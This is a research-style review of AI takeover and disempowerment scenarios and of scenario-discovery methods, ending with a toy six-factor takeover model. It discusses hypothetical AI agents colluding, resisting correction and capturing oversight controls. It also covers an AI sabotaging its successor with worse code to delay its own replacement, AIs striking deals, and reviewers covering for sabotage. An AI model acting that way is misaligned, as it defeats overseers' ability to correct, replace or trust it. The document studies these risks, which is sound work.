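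This is a good criticism, though Jedlička overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolt, and give reasons why each would get weaker. The disagreement is about timing. A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička is probably right that an early backlash could stop the slide, but if comfortable living standards delay the backlash by twenty years, it may come too late. He also thinks the social conflict could itself be among the most consequential disruptions.

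Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, comes closest to deliberately testing premises. He assumes that no actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with unlimited ambitions, then asks whether catastrophe is still plausible. He thinks it is, because AI could cause many smaller harms that aggravate each other, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons and unemployment. One can imagine, for instance, a government weakened by disinformation handling an engineered disease badly.

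Removing three of the standard premises together is the right kind of test. But Bales acknowledges that he leaves out the ways AI could help, such as better cyber defence, and that he aims only to show that the scenario deserves attention. His argument can therefore show that a route to catastrophe remains without those premises, but not whether the remaining risk is nearly as large as the original or a hundredth of it.

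### A patchwork of specialised agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take up Drexler's idea and ask what would happen if the services began to work together very well. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that human-level general ability could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, four agents together do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. The first has to produce a financial report, so it gets a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends.

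The case for expecting general intelligence to emerge from many specialised agents working together is mostly about cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and then need software to send each task to the right one. Standard protocols for communication between agents make this easier. General intelligence might then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for dividing up the work.

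They attach several risks to this arrangement:

- **Nobody notices.** Developers can test a single model before release, but nobody releases a network, so there may be no obvious moment to test it.
- **The agents collude.** Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without exchanging any messages, and agents could settle on more harmful strategies in the same way.
- **Nobody is responsible.** When hundreds of agents contribute to a decision, it's hard to say which one caused the harm.
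- **A group of agents gains too much power.** It could outcompete the rest of the network and use its resources to resist correction.
- **Someone captures the controls.** The central system that enforces the rules is itself a target, for powerful people or for the patchwork AGI.

Still, Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. They could charge fees for harmful activity, limit which agents may contact each other, and halt trading when something looks wrong, as stock exchanges do.

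The proposal calls for several layers of protection, which it says work well together only if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. But it also says that many of the agents may be copies of one base model, and counts this as an advantage because it reduces conflict within the group. If the agents and the AI overseer come from one lineage, they may also share its flaws. The safety of a patchwork therefore depends on how many lineages it contains, which the word "patchwork" doesn't make clear. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents might lose customers to careless ones unless the market rewards certification.

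The hypothesis also depends on single models continuing to have gaps in their abilities. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model was close to having all the required skills, and that most couldn't handle software tasks longer than about three hours. Single models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the argument that the network will reach generality before any single model does. The cost argument for using specialists still holds.

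### Would the AIs in AI 2027 trust each other?

The forum writer Gatlen accepts most of *AI 2027* but adds one to three years to its timeline and disputes three of its premises about how the AIs relate to each other.

One assumption is that Agent-4 willingly builds Agent-5. Like the humans, Agent-4 has to make a smarter successor share its goals, and in the story it has about a month to do so. Gatlen estimates a 7.4% chance that it succeeds and a 21.3% chance that it at least believes it has. If it doesn't believe so, Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that it delays its replacement by three months or more, perhaps by quietly writing worse code. Together, these estimates imply about a 46% chance of a long delay. Gatlen says the numbers are intuitions, so they are less precise than the decimal places suggest.

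A three-month delay matters in this story because DeepCent is only two months behind, but it may not help humanity much. Gatlen expects competitive pressure to eventually make Agent-4 go ahead whether or not it has solved the problem. Agent-5 might then betray Agent-4, and people would still face a superintelligence that doesn't share their goals. The delay helps people only if they use it or catch Agent-4 stalling.

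Gatlen also doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI could make their deal. The weaker AI can't check whether the stronger one is building their joint successor honestly. Nobody knows how to extract one AI's values and blend them with another's, and working it out could take so long that people become suspicious. As an alternative, Gatlen imagines a lottery in which the loser deletes itself. Suppose open conflict would destroy both AIs 50% of the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and its rival 10%. A lottery that Agent-5 had an 80% chance of winning and its rival 20% would double each AI's chance of survival. But neither AI can be sure that the loser will delete itself.

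It is unclear how failed cooperation would affect people. In Gatlen's numbers, a deal guarantees that some AI takes control, while conflict gives a 50% chance that neither does. But the conflict might include bombed data centres and two nuclear powers acting on their AIs' advice, so failed cooperation makes the peaceful route to extinction less likely and a violent route more likely.

Finally, Gatlen thinks other American companies would matter. *AI 2027* says a small lead becomes a huge gap during an intelligence explosion, yet DeepCent stays close when the other American companies don't. The scenario explains this by having China steal Agent-2, which DeepCent can build on. Gatlen still expects a closer race because staff and ideas move between companies, elite researchers are scarce, and a president would hesitate to anger several technology giants by favouring one. Gatlen isn't sure how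 much this would change the ending, and elsewhere suggests that an AI as capable as Agent-5 could take over even faster than in the story.

### Sorting takeover stories by their assumptions

A two-part analysis from 2021 was an early attempt to find out which assumptions separate these stories. It compared seven AI takeover scenarios, including Christiano's two stories, Critch's network of companies, and the classic story of one AI that suddenly becomes superintelligent. It distinguished all seven by how fast AI improves, whether one AI or many take over, and what goals the AIs have.

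A more useful finding is that writers of these stories replace one demanding assumption with another. An AI that starts with nothing and alarms everyone immediately has to be extraordinarily capable to win, while one that already runs factories and power grids needs much less ability. But the writer of a slow story has to explain why people kept deploying dangerous systems for years after the warning signs, which requires assuming strong competitive pressure or very poor decisions. This trade-off is why replacing a single AI with many often leaves the catastrophe in place.

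They also invented new scenarios by changing the settings. In one, each country has military AIs that are loyal to their operators but bad at predicting each other, which leads to a war nobody wanted. They suggested that a scenario is more plausible if it still happens when people choose differently at several points, which is effectively a robustness test.

The comparison has two large limitations here. All seven scenarios involve general-purpose AIs that act as agents, so it doesn't cover a world of bounded services. Its ratings, such as "moderate" or "low" for how well quick fixes would work, are the writers' judgement.

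### Does a different architecture remove the danger?

These arguments may suggest that changing how AI is deployed usually changes the route to catastrophe and rarely removes the danger. The table compares them on this point.

| Deployment | Does catastrophe follow? | Main route | Timing | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few AIs running as coordinated copies | Yes, extinction | The AI gains promotion, builds its successor and makes a deal with its rival | A few years | Readable reasoning and a slower race |
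| Bounded services under human direction | Not by default | Misuse, or services that start to act like an agent | Unclear | Keeping tasks bounded |
| Many AIs pursuing measurable goals | Yes, humans lose control | Misleading targets, then possibly a cascade of failures | Slow, perhaps with a sudden end | Less dependence on AI |
| Competing automated companies | Yes, extinction | Production uses up what people need to live | Gradual | Rules for the whole market |
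| Obedient AIs in nearly every job | Yes, disempowerment and perhaps extinction | People lose their economic and political leverage | Gradual | Protecting human influence |
| Many powers, limited agents, slower change | Plausibly | Several harms aggravate each other | Decades | Tackling connected harms together |
| A network of specialised agents | Possibly | Unnoticed general ability, collusion or capture | Gradual or sudden | Market rules and monitoring of groups |
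| Rival AIs that distrust each other | Unclear | Stalling or open conflict | Months later than in *AI 2027* | Using the delay to catch the AI |

The route differs in every row, and so does the most useful policy. Catastrophe follows in four rows, remains open in three, and is clearly not the default in only one. The claim therefore holds up as a description of these arguments.

We can't infer from these scenarios what usually happens when the architecture changes, because most of their writers set out to describe a catastrophe. People rarely write detailed scenarios in which a network of AI services does the world's bookkeeping for thirty years without a catastrophe.

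The word "catastrophe" also covers different outcomes. Nearly everyone dies in *AI 2027*. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people could be rich and safe but have no influence over the future. Many readers would agree that this is terrible, but if only extinction counts as catastrophe, the conclusion that catastrophe follows holds under fewer changes to the deployment assumptions.

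Even if a route to catastrophe remains possible under a different kind of deployment, we still don't know how probable it is. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says he could remove almost every aggravating factor in his talk and some risk would remain. That would be true whether the risk fell from 30% to 25% or from 30% to 1%, but the difference would matter a lot to a government choosing between architectures. He also thinks people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment, so having more systems isn't automatically safer.

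The arguments suggest first varying the premises that competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions, and that AIs end up with permissions so broad that people can't take back control. Most of the routes to catastrophe that survive assume both, though they differ widely in the number of AIs. Drexler rejects both, which is largely why catastrophe isn't the default outcome in his world of services.

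## How scenario discovery finds the assumptions that matter

Competition and broad permissions are only two of the premises worth varying, and nobody can write a full story for every combination. People who plan water supplies, flood defences and energy systems have the same problem. Since the early 2000s, some have dealt with it through scenario discovery, which can involve running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times.

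Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery as an alternative to narrative scenario planning (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). In narrative planning, a writer picks some assumptions and works out what follows from them. In scenario discovery, an analyst works out what follows from many combinations of assumptions, then looks for the assumptions that the bad outcomes have in common.

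### What one run of a model means

Scenario discovery relies on what Steven Bankes, a researcher at RAND, called exploratory modeling. His paper *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (RAND, 1993) defines it as using computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty. He contrasts this with building a model to predict what a system will do.

Engineers have good reason to trust a digital wind tunnel's predictions because they can check them against experiments, but nobody can check a combat model of World War III this way. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) says that running a model like this is an experiment on the model rather than a prediction about the world, and that the result has the form "if we assume X, then Y follows".

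The same goes for a whole ensemble. If 300 out of 1,000 runs of an AI model end in catastrophe, that doesn't mean the risk is 30%, because the analyst decided how often each assumption would appear. A different choice could have produced 100 catastrophes or 600.

Model runs are still useful because people are bad at working out what several interacting assumptions imply. Bankes notes that even quite simple models can surprise the people who built them. He is much less keen on big models, and tells a fictional story in which the US military builds a combat simulation that includes everything. It has millions of lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases. Then someone finds a case where a tiny change in an input greatly changes the result, and the project eventually collapses, though work on its successor starts immediately.

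Bankes prefers to build small models that each answer one question, and to add detail only where early runs show that it matters. In his view, extra detail makes an untestable model look realistic without making it more accurate. This is good advice for AI, where a researcher could easily spend a year modelling data centres without learning whether the number of lineages matters.

### Changing one assumption at a time

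Changing one assumption at a time to see whether the result changes can give badly wrong answers. It is the obvious test and takes few runs, only 11 for ten yes-or-no factors.

Suppose a basement floods only if it rains hard and the pump fails. An analyst who starts from a dry day with a working pump and changes one factor at a time sees no flood, and concludes that neither factor matters. An analyst who starts from a storm with a broken pump finds that changing either factor prevents the flood, and concludes that each is decisive. Changing one assumption at a time in an AI scenario has the same problem, because the result depends on which scenario somebody happened to write.

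Bankes also criticizes modellers for often trying a handful of variations on a complex simulation and calling that a sensitivity analysis. A small change in one input can make the outcome jump, and a handful of runs could easily miss the jump.

Variance-based indices avoid the need for a starting point. The analyst varies everything at once and asks how much of the variation in the outcome is due to each factor. Let Y be the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for no flood) and X the factor. The first-order index is

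Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y|X] is the average outcome for a given value of X, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The index therefore measures how much the average outcome moves when X changes, with all the other factors averaged out. The total-effect index is

E[Var(Y | all factors except X)] / Var(Y)

To measure the total effect of a factor X, the analyst fixes every other factor, measures how much the outcome still varies, and averages that variation over all settings of the other factors. The result includes the effects of X's interactions with other factors.

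If rain and pump failure occur independently, each in half of the runs, then a quarter of the runs flood and Var(Y) is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The flood rate is 1/2 with rain and 0 without it, and those two values have a variance of 1/16. The first-order index for rain is therefore 1/3. Its total-effect index is 2/3, and the difference shows that rain has a large joint effect with another input.

The first-order index can miss a factor that matters. Suppose two friends each pick one of two cafés at random, and fail to meet if they pick differently. Whichever café one friend picks, they fail to meet half the time, so both first-order indices are zero. Both total-effect indices are 1. Anyone who used first-order indices to decide which factors to keep would drop both friends' choices, even though these are the only factors that affect whether they meet.

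The total-effect index catches this case, but it doesn't show which other factor is involved or which values cause the problem. For example, suppose a second basement floods if either of two pipes bursts, and each pipe bursts in half of the runs. The indices are the same as for rain and the pump, 1/3 and 2/3. Yet one reliable pump is enough to protect the first basement, while the owner of the second has to fix both pipes. A government choosing between AI safeguards would want to know whether one safeguard is enough or whether it needs more than one.

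Both indices also depend on how often each value appears in the runs, which is a problem when people disagree about the probabilities. The total-effect index is still a good way to shorten a long list of factors, but finding which combinations of values are dangerous requires a different method.

### The steps of scenario discovery

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published the standard demonstration of scenario discovery in 2010. They asked when a policy to get 25% of US electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025 would cost too much. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes the set-up. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free modelling package EMA Workbench, repeats the search on the original data. The results below come from the tutorial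 and differ slightly from those in the 2010 article because the software works a little differently.

The steps are:

1. State the outcome of interest. Here it was an unacceptably high economic cost. The definition has to be exact enough for a computer to apply it to every run.
2. List the uncertain factors and give each a range. There were nine, including the supply of low-cost biomass (plant material for making fuel), from 450 to 1,000 million tons, and the production cost of biofuel, from $67 to $134 per unit.
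3. Sample combinations. Trying five values of each factor in every possible combination would take nearly two million runs. Bryant and Lempert used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. This covers every range evenly with far fewer runs.
4. Run the model for each combination. They used an existing simulation that calculates costs and greenhouse gas emissions, and the dataset has 882 runs.
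5. Label the runs. In 89 of them, about 10%, the cost was unacceptably high.
6. Search for boxes, meaning limits on a few factors that together pick out most of the high-cost runs and not much else.
7. Check whether any of those limits could be there by chance.
8. Turn each box that passes into a short story about how the policy fails. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews to evaluate the results of this process.

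The fifth step involves more judgement than it seems to. With a slightly lower cost limit, more runs would count as failures and the search might produce a different box, so it's worth repeating the search with several limits. For AI, an analyst would also need separate labels for whether a catastrophe happens, when, and by which route.

The usual search handles only a yes-or-no label, but there may be five routes, so analysts normally search once for each class of outcome. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tried this on 286 runs of a climate and economics model, sorted into five classes of interest and a remainder. It worked very well for one class and badly for another, where the box held only 13 of the 28 runs in that class. They also tested a version that handles all the classes in one search, but it failed to explain the class that the separate searches had explained best. They call the results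 inconclusive, so separate searches still look like the sensible default.

Scenario discovery is often one stage of robust decision making, a process Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. The analyst starts with a proposed policy, uses scenario discovery to find the conditions under which it fails, changes the policy to deal with them, and repeats the analysis. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another policy would do better in the future that seems most likely. If the renewable energy policy fails when biomass is scarce, for example, the government could relax the target whenever biomass gets too expensive, and then look for the conditions under which the new version fails.

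### How PRIM finds a box

Analysts most often search for boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains every run, with no limits on any factor.
2. List all the thin slices that could come off the box. A numerical factor offers two, one from the top of its range and one from the bottom. In the renewable energy example each slice is about 10% of the runs still in the box. A factor with categories offers one slice per category.
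3. For each slice, calculate what share of the remaining runs would have the outcome of interest. This share is the density. Remove the slice that raises it most.
4. Repeat on the smaller box until few runs remain, keeping a record of every box along the way.
5. Try pasting thin slices back onto the edges, and keep any that improve the box. An early cut can turn out to be unnecessary once later cuts have removed the runs that made it look useful.
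6. Choose one of the recorded boxes. To look for a second box, set aside the runs inside the first and start again.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so a bad early cut loses only a few runs and later cuts can make up for it. The main alternative, CART, splits the runs in two at the best dividing line, then keeps splitting each part in the same way. It needs less supervision but tends to produce many boxes.

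PRIM can still get stuck, because it chooses each cut only by its immediate effect. In the café example, the cases where the friends miss each other fall in two separate boxes. Removing either choice by either friend leaves the density at exactly 50%, so no first cut is better than any other. PRIM would have to make one of these cuts, with no gain in density, before a second cut could isolate one of the boxes.

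### Coverage, density and interpretability

Analysts judge a box by three measures. Two have simple formulas:

Coverage = runs with the outcome inside the box / all runs with the outcome

Density = runs with the outcome inside the box / all runs inside the box

Low coverage means the box misses many of the ways to reach the outcome, and low density means it includes many harmless combinations. Neither number is a real-world probability, for the same reason that the share of catastrophic runs isn't one.

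The third measure, interpretability, has no agreed formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, calls it "some decreasing function" of the number of boxes and the number of factors they limit. In practice, people just count the boxes and factors, and ter Horst and colleagues repeat the advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with limits on two or three factors.

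The three measures trade off against each other, as the renewable energy data show. The run counts in this table are calculated from the shares that the tutorial reports.

| Box | Runs inside | High-cost runs inside | Coverage | Density | Factors with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| Chosen box | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| Chosen box without the limit on biofuel cost | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |
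| Strictest box | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |

Every run in the strictest box is a failure, but the box misses half of the failures and takes six conditions to describe. No formula can decide which row is best. A regulator who wants to know every way a policy could fail should care most about coverage. Someone designing a warning system should care more about density, because they will lose credibility after a few false alarms.

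### Limits that appear by chance

PRIM makes many comparisons, so it will sometimes limit a factor unrelated to the outcome. Analysts use two checks to detect this.

The resampling test draws random subsets of the runs, repeats the search on each one, and counts how often each factor gets a limit. EMA Workbench did this ten times. Biomass supply, the price of backup biomass and the responsiveness of transport demand got a limit every time. Biofuel cost got a limit nine times, two other factors did twice, and the remaining three never did.

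For the second check, the analyst removes one limit and sees how much worse the box gets. Without its limit on biofuel cost, the chosen box has 95 runs, 68 of them high-cost. The limit removes eight of those runs, only one of them high-cost. Chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the limit matters. For each of the other three limits, the probability is below one in 100,000. These figures, called quasi-p-values, overstate the evidence for the limits because PRIM picked each cut as the best of many.

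The tutorial drops biofuel cost because it did badly in the second check, despite doing well in the first. This lowers density by about five percentage points, but coverage rises slightly and the scenario's description gets shorter.

The three remaining conditions are that low-cost biomass is fairly scarce (under about 756 million tons), backup biomass costs more than $150 a ton, and a 10% rise in price reduces demand for transport by only about 2% to 4%. In this scenario, the law forces fuel companies to buy a lot of biomass, the cheap supply runs out, and drivers keep buying fuel as it gets more expensive.

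After setting the first box aside, EMA Workbench searched the other 787 runs, which contained the remaining 21 of the 89 failures. It found no second box that met the required score of 0.8, and the best scored 0.35. (The tutorial calls this score coverage, but no whole number of runs out of 21 or 89 gives 0.35, so it is almost certainly density.) Nearly a quarter of the failures therefore have no simple explanation.

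CART, run on the same data, also picked out demand and the price of backup biomass, but never used biomass supply. Its best box had 61% coverage and 64% density. Both methods picked out demand and the backup price, so the evidence for those two is stronger than the evidence for biomass supply.

### Yes-or-no premises

Most deployment premises are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the copies share a memory, or have only a few possible answers. This is a problem for PRIM, because the thinnest slice it can remove along a yes-or-no factor is about half the box.

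Suppose a box has 100 runs, 30 of them catastrophic. Excluding one answer to a yes-or-no question removes 50 runs, including eight catastrophes, and raises the density of catastrophes from 30% to 44%. Narrowing the range of a numerical factor to remove five harmless runs raises it only to 31.6%. The basic rule picks the yes-or-no cut because the gain is bigger, even though that cut removes more than a quarter of the catastrophes.

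Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend dividing the gain in density by the number of runs removed. The yes-or-no cut then scores 14/50, or 0.28 percentage points per run, and the thin slice scores 1.6/5, or about 0.32, so the algorithm removes the thin slice first. A second version also multiplies the score by the number of runs left in the box, which favours small cuts even more.

They compared the rules on three datasets. The choice of rule made almost no difference with only continuous factors, and a small difference with whole-number factors. The third dataset had 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 factors of mixed types. On this dataset, the basic rule kept cutting the categorical factors, and both adjusted rules found boxes with better coverage and density. This is only one mixed dataset, but we would expect this result from the arithmetic.

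PRIM is unnecessary when there are only a few factors and all of them are yes-or-no. Six such factors give 64 combinations. A box can require "yes" for a factor, require "no", or leave it open, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible boxes, and a computer can score all of them in moments. This exhaustive search also solves the café problem, because it doesn't depend on the first cut looking promising. An analyst could add a numerical factor, such as the speed of AI progress, by running all 64 combinations at many different speeds.

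Some premises framed as yes-or-no are matters of degree. For instance, people might be able to read 40% of an AI's reasoning. Treating readability as a number would let the search find roughly where the outcome changes, but the modeller would have to decide what effect 40% readability has, and there may be little evidence to base that on.

Boxes also fit some patterns badly. If the outcome depends on whether one quantity exceeds another, such as whether a company's lead is longer than the pause it needs, the boundary runs diagonally and boxes can only approximate it with steps. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a method that makes slanted cuts, and it did no better overall than PRIM and CART. Slanted cuts are hard to explain, since each one is a weighted sum of several factors. When the analyst already suspects that such a comparison matters, it's simpler to add the difference between the two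 quantities as a factor.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection to scenario discovery is that it can find only what somebody put into the model. The renewable energy model had nine factors, mostly about biofuel and oil, so the search could not have found that a war or a change of government would make the policy fail. Bankes warns that modellers tend to include whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest, which biases the results in a consistent direction.

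The results depend as much on the model's rules as on the list of factors. If a modeller writes a rule that AIs can take over only when people can't read their reasoning, unreadable reasoning will be present in 100% of the simulated takeovers simply because the modeller assumed it. This problem is worse for AI than for energy, because energy analysts can check at least some of their rules against measured costs and past behaviour, while nobody has data on AI takeovers.

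Bankes's answer is to use several models. If nobody can show that one model is correct, there's no reason to rely on only one, and the conclusions worth keeping are those that hold in all the plausible ones. The rival catastrophe arguments are useful here because they imply different models. In one, the copies of an AI conspire, while in another every AI is obedient and people lose their leverage anyway. If unreadable reasoning matters in the first model but not in the second, its importance depends on which account of the danger is right.

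Using several models is better than using one, but there are infinitely many plausible models, and people with similar backgrounds may all leave out the same thing. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) treats the choice of which models and cases to run as the central problem of the method. It concludes that analysts should validate their research strategy, since they can't validate the models. Critics can then challenge the analysis by proposing a plausible model that the analysts left out and showing that it changes the answer.

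The objection is a much bigger problem for findings that a premise doesn't matter than for findings that it does. An analyst can show that a conclusion depends on a premise by finding one plausible model in which replacing the premise changes the conclusion. Bankes makes a similar point when he says that a single plausible model can refute a mistaken common-sense argument. To show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the premise, the analyst would have to check every plausible model, which is impossible. So a finding that a conclusion depends on shared memory can be fairly secure, but a finding that shared memory doesn't matter always applies only to the models somebody tried.

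Both findings require someone to decide which models are plausible, and no algorithm can do that. The lecture slides *Scenario discovery* (2025) warn students not to let exploratory modeling replace their judgement.

### The 2026 proposal for AI governance

In 2026, an author on an AI safety forum proposed using these tools in AI governance. The author had seen many AI scenarios and probability forecasts, along with models built for particular questions, but no computational exploratory modeling.

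The proposal is for an open-source model that can generate tens of thousands of scenarios. Think tanks would adapt it to find the conditions under which their policies fail. They would then pick signposts, observable events that trigger a prepared change of plan. A consultancy could do the technical work for think tanks that lack the staff. The author's examples are mostly geopolitical: whether China blockades Taiwan, whether the chip factories there survive, and whether the Dutch government would agree to restrict exports of chip-making machines.

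The author expects no major hurdles in applying a proven method to a new field. This looks too optimistic, because Bryant and Lempert could start from an existing model of energy costs, whereas anyone working on AI takeover would have to build a model and defend rules that many experts reject. The author acknowledges some risks, including that think tanks using the same base model might all miss the same thing. The proposal also barely covers lineages, shared memory or review, so a model built from it would need extra factors before it could test the premises of a story like *AI 2027*.

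No published study appears to have applied scenario discovery to AI deployment since then. ter Horst and colleagues, also writing in 2026, mention uses in health systems, climate adaptation, tourism and logistics but not AI, though they don't claim the list is complete. A likely reason for the gap is that people who disagree about AI catastrophe have rarely written their views down as rules that a computer could run. Computing costs can't explain it, because the software is free and a laptop could run a simple model with six yes-or-no premises.

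## A worked example: varying deployment in a simple takeover model

A model with six yes-or-no premises is small enough to check by hand, so it is a good way to see what these methods find and miss. The one below is an illustration made for this text, with deliberately crude rules and no data behind it. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) describes an experiment that also began without a proper simulation, using only a list of conditions that came from one analyst's thinking and some group brainstorming.

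### Six factors and two rules

Most of the factors come from the plot of *AI 2027*. Fast adoption comes from the arguments about gradual disempowerment.

- G, misaligned goals: the most capable AIs want something their developers don't want.
- L, one lineage: all the AIs that do important work descend from one trained model.
- C, unreadable communication: people can't read what the AIs tell each other.
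- R, related reviewer: whatever checks an AI's work comes from the same lineage as that AI.
- W, wide permissions: the AIs can act on important systems without asking.
- T, fast adoption: companies and governments hand work to AI faster than institutions can adjust.

A run counts as a catastrophe if it ends in either a coordinated takeover or gradual loss of control. A coordinated takeover happens if G, W and L hold and at least one of C and R holds. That is, a single misaligned lineage with real power succeeds unless people can both read its messages and get an honest second opinion. Gradual loss of control happens if W and T hold and L doesn't. In this case no single AI can take over, but competing AIs absorb more and more of the work until people have no leverage left.

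Six yes-or-no factors give 64 runs. G, W and L all hold in eight of them, and six of those eight end in takeover. The other two do not, because neither C nor R holds. W and T hold without L in another eight runs, all of which end in gradual loss, bringing the total to 14 catastrophes.

The takeover rule is a small fault tree, a diagram safety engineers use to trace an unwanted event back to its causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses such trees and assigns a probability to each step to estimate risk. The 64 runs have no probabilities, but if every factor were a coin flip, the rules would give a 22% risk of catastrophe. Making wide permissions 90% likely would raise it to 39%.

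### One change at a time

The run closest to the race ending of *AI 2027* is the one where all six factors hold, and it ends in takeover. Changing one factor at a time takes six more runs:

- Without misaligned goals, or without wide permissions, there is no catastrophe.
- With several lineages, gradual loss replaces the takeover.
- Without unreadable communication, without a related reviewer, or without fast adoption, the takeover still happens.

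Readable communication and an unrelated reviewer prevent the takeover if both are present. Each looks useless alone because the AIs can still exploit the absence of the other. Someone who tested each only on its own would make the mistake of putting all their effort into alignment and permissions, and would probably cancel the budget for oversight.

There are 15 ways to change two factors at once, and the one-at-a-time results correctly predict the outcome of 12. One exception is changing communication and review together. Another is combining several lineages with slow adoption, which ends safely even though neither change is enough alone. The third is combining good goals with several lineages. Giving the AIs good goals prevents the catastrophe, but if they are also split into several lineages, it still happens, as gradual loss.

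*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains why modellers still use the one-at-a-time method. They are comfortable near their starting point, and if they change only one factor, they know what caused any change in the result. But with ten numerical factors, by the paper's geometric argument, the method leaves over 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. In the takeover model, it covers seven of the 64 possible runs. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) gives another reason for using the method, which is that some models are slow to run, but this doesn't apply to a model that anyone can run on paper.

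### Boxes for takeover

The next step is to search all 64 runs for a box that contains most of the takeovers (high coverage) and few harmless runs (high density).

| Box | Runs | Takeovers | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 64 | 6 | 9% | 100% |
| G, W and L | 8 | 6 | 75% | 100% |
| G, W, L and C | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% |

The three-factor box describes a misaligned single lineage with wide permissions. It contains every takeover, along with two harmless runs in which both safeguards are in place. Adding unreadable communication as a fourth condition removes the harmless runs, but it also removes two takeovers in which people can read everything and the reviewer is related.

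A second box, which requires G, W, L and R with C absent, can recover the two missing takeovers. Together the two boxes have perfect density and coverage, but they just restate the takeover rule. The search would be much more useful in a model with hundreds of interacting rules, where nobody could find the answer by reading the rules.

When both routes are lumped together, a box requiring only wide permissions and fast adoption contains 11 of the 14 catastrophes, at a density of 69%. The box has no condition on misaligned goals, so someone who searched only for "catastrophe" could overlook the factor required for every takeover.

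### Why the number of lineages seems not to matter

Catastrophe occurs in 6 of 32 runs with one lineage and 8 of 32 with several. From these totals alone, a reader would reasonably conclude that the number of lineages hardly matters.

The first-order index, which measures how far the average outcome moves when one factor changes, leads to the same conclusion. The two rates are 0.1875 and 0.25, and their variance is about 0.001. The variance of the outcome over all 64 runs is 14/64 × 50/64, or about 0.171. Dividing the first variance by the second gives an index of 0.006.

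Now match up the runs that are identical except for L. There are 32 such pairs:

- In three pairs, having several lineages prevents a catastrophe.
- In five pairs, having several lineages causes one.
- In three pairs, a catastrophe happens either way but by a different route.
- In the other 21 pairs, nothing bad happens either way.

So L determines whether there is a catastrophe in eight of the 32 pairs, but its effects go in opposite directions and mostly cancel in the average. They don't cancel in the total-effect index, which measures how much the outcome still varies when every other factor is fixed. Each of the eight pairs has a variance of 1/4 and the rest have none, so the average is 1/16. Dividing that by the outcome's total variance, 0.171, gives an index of about 0.37.

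| Factor | Catastrophes if yes (of 32) | Catastrophes if no (of 32) | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, misaligned goals | 10 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| L, one lineage | 6 | 8 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| C, unreadable communication | 8 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| R, related reviewer | 8 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| W, wide permissions | 14 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| T, fast adoption | 11 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

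L ties for last place by first-order index but for second by total effect. All six factors have a larger total effect than first-order effect, which *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) treats as the sign of an interaction. The first-order indices add up to 0.44, so interactions account for more than half of the variation.

Testing one factor at a time can miss even more in real models. The software guide *sensobol* (2021) works through a population growth model in which first-order effects explain only about a quarter of the variation. Most of the rest comes from two factors acting together, which such a test would have missed.

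Even the total-effect index leaves out the three pairs where only the route changes, because it counts a takeover and a gradual loss as the same outcome. If we count only takeovers, the effect of lineages is obvious without an index, because there are six takeovers with one lineage and none with several.

### Changing the rules

The "or" in the takeover rule, which has stayed fixed so far, is also an assumption, and there is a decent case for replacing it with "and". An unrelated reviewer might notice sabotage even if it couldn't read the AIs' messages, and people reading the messages might catch a plot even if the reviewer covered for it. Takeover would then require both unreadable communication and a related reviewer.

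With that one change, takeovers fall from six to two. The box with G, W and L still contains all of them, but its density drops from 75% to 25%. The advice also changes, because a government can now prevent takeover by providing either safeguard, whereas the original rule required both.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a reason to be wary of the optimistic rule. Safety techniques can share failure modes and so fail together. If the reviewer relies mainly on reading the AIs' messages, unreadable communication defeats both safeguards at once. This supports the "or" rule but does not prove it.

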